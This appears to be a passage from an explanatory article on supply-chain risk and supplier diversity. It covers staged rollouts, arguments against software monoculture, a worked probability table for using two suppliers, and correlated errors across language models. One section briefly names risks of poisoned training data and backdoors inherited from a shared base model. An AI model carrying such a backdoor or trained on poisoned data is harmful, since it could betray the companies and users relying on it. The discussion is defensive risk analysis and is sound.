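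A staged rollout is less reliable against malware than against a fault that crashes computers. Malware that quietly copies credentials may reach every stage before anyone notices. An attacker who controls a supplier's release process may also be able to skip the supplier's stages, so a customer is safer enforcing its own.

The forum thread *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* discusses phased rollouts for packages in general. One critic replied that this misses the purpose of a waiting period, during which scanners could in principle examine a release before any member of the public installs it. A phased rollout still exposes some users from the start.

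### The argument against monoculture

The other remedy is to use different components. In 2003 the security researcher Dan Geer and six colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, in which one flaw in Windows could bring down most of the world's computers at once. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry. The CrowdStrike failure illustrates their point, since the faulty file did not affect Macs or Linux computers.

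In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show that monoculture can do harm even without an attack or a sudden failure. They model two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants, each ranking them with either a shared algorithm or its own independent but less accurate judgement. Each firm may do best by choosing the algorithm, yet together they may hire worse people than if both had used their own judgement. This is because firms that share a ranking repeat the same mistakes, while a firm that ranks independently can spot a good applicant whom the other has overlooked. Similar incentives could lead companies to converge on one supplier even when variety would be better for them as a group.

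### Two suppliers in numbers

Suppose a company has 100 systems, and each component it might use has a 1% chance of being compromised each year. The table compares using one component in all 100 systems with using two independent components in 50 systems each.

| | One component | Two components, 50 systems each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of systems compromised per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing all 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
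| Chance of losing exactly 50 | 0% | 1.98% |
| Chance of losing any | 1% | 1.99% |

With a second supplier, the chance of losing all 100 falls from 1% to 0.01% (0.01 × 0.01), because attackers have to compromise both components. The chance of some loss nearly doubles, from 1% to 1.99% (1 − 0.99²), because compromising either component is enough.

This is a good trade if the company mainly wants to keep part of its service running. It can be a bad one if the main danger is theft and all the assistants can read the same customer database, because a thief then needs only one compromised component and each added supplier is another way in. With ten suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised in a given year is 9.6%. The company can avoid this problem by giving each half of its systems access only to its own customers' records, so a compromise in one half does not expose the other's.

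The calculation also assumes that the suppliers fail independently. Suppose instead that both check their releases with the same security scanner, and that attackers can compromise both at once through it. If the scanner accounts for 0.1 percentage points of each component's 1% risk, the chance of losing all 100 systems is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure in the table.

### What two suppliers may share

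Different companies' language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and on a task screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

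Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to agree more. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed, so a company that picks the two best models may get less variety than it expects. The study measured ordinary mistakes, not backdoors, and two models can make the same mistake without sharing a vulnerability. Its results matter most to a company that wants to use one model to check another's answers.

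For attacks, the company needs to know which components its suppliers have in common. Thapa and colleagues count training data, model weights, software libraries and cloud providers as parts of the AI supply chain, and the booking company could find an overlap in any of them:

- Two developers may train their models on the same poisoned pages from Common Crawl.
- Two vendors may sell differently named assistants fine-tuned from the same Qwen model, with any backdoor that model contains.
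- Two hosted models may run in the same company's data centres.
- The engineers may call both models through LiteLLM, so that one bad release exposes the keys to both.

An inventory of components can reveal some of this overlap before the company pays for a second supplier, but developers often disclose too little about their training data to rule out the first item. The last item is the easiest to fix, because the engineers can connect half the assistants to their model without LiteLLM. If they use another gateway instead, they also have to trust its publisher to keep its release credentials safe.
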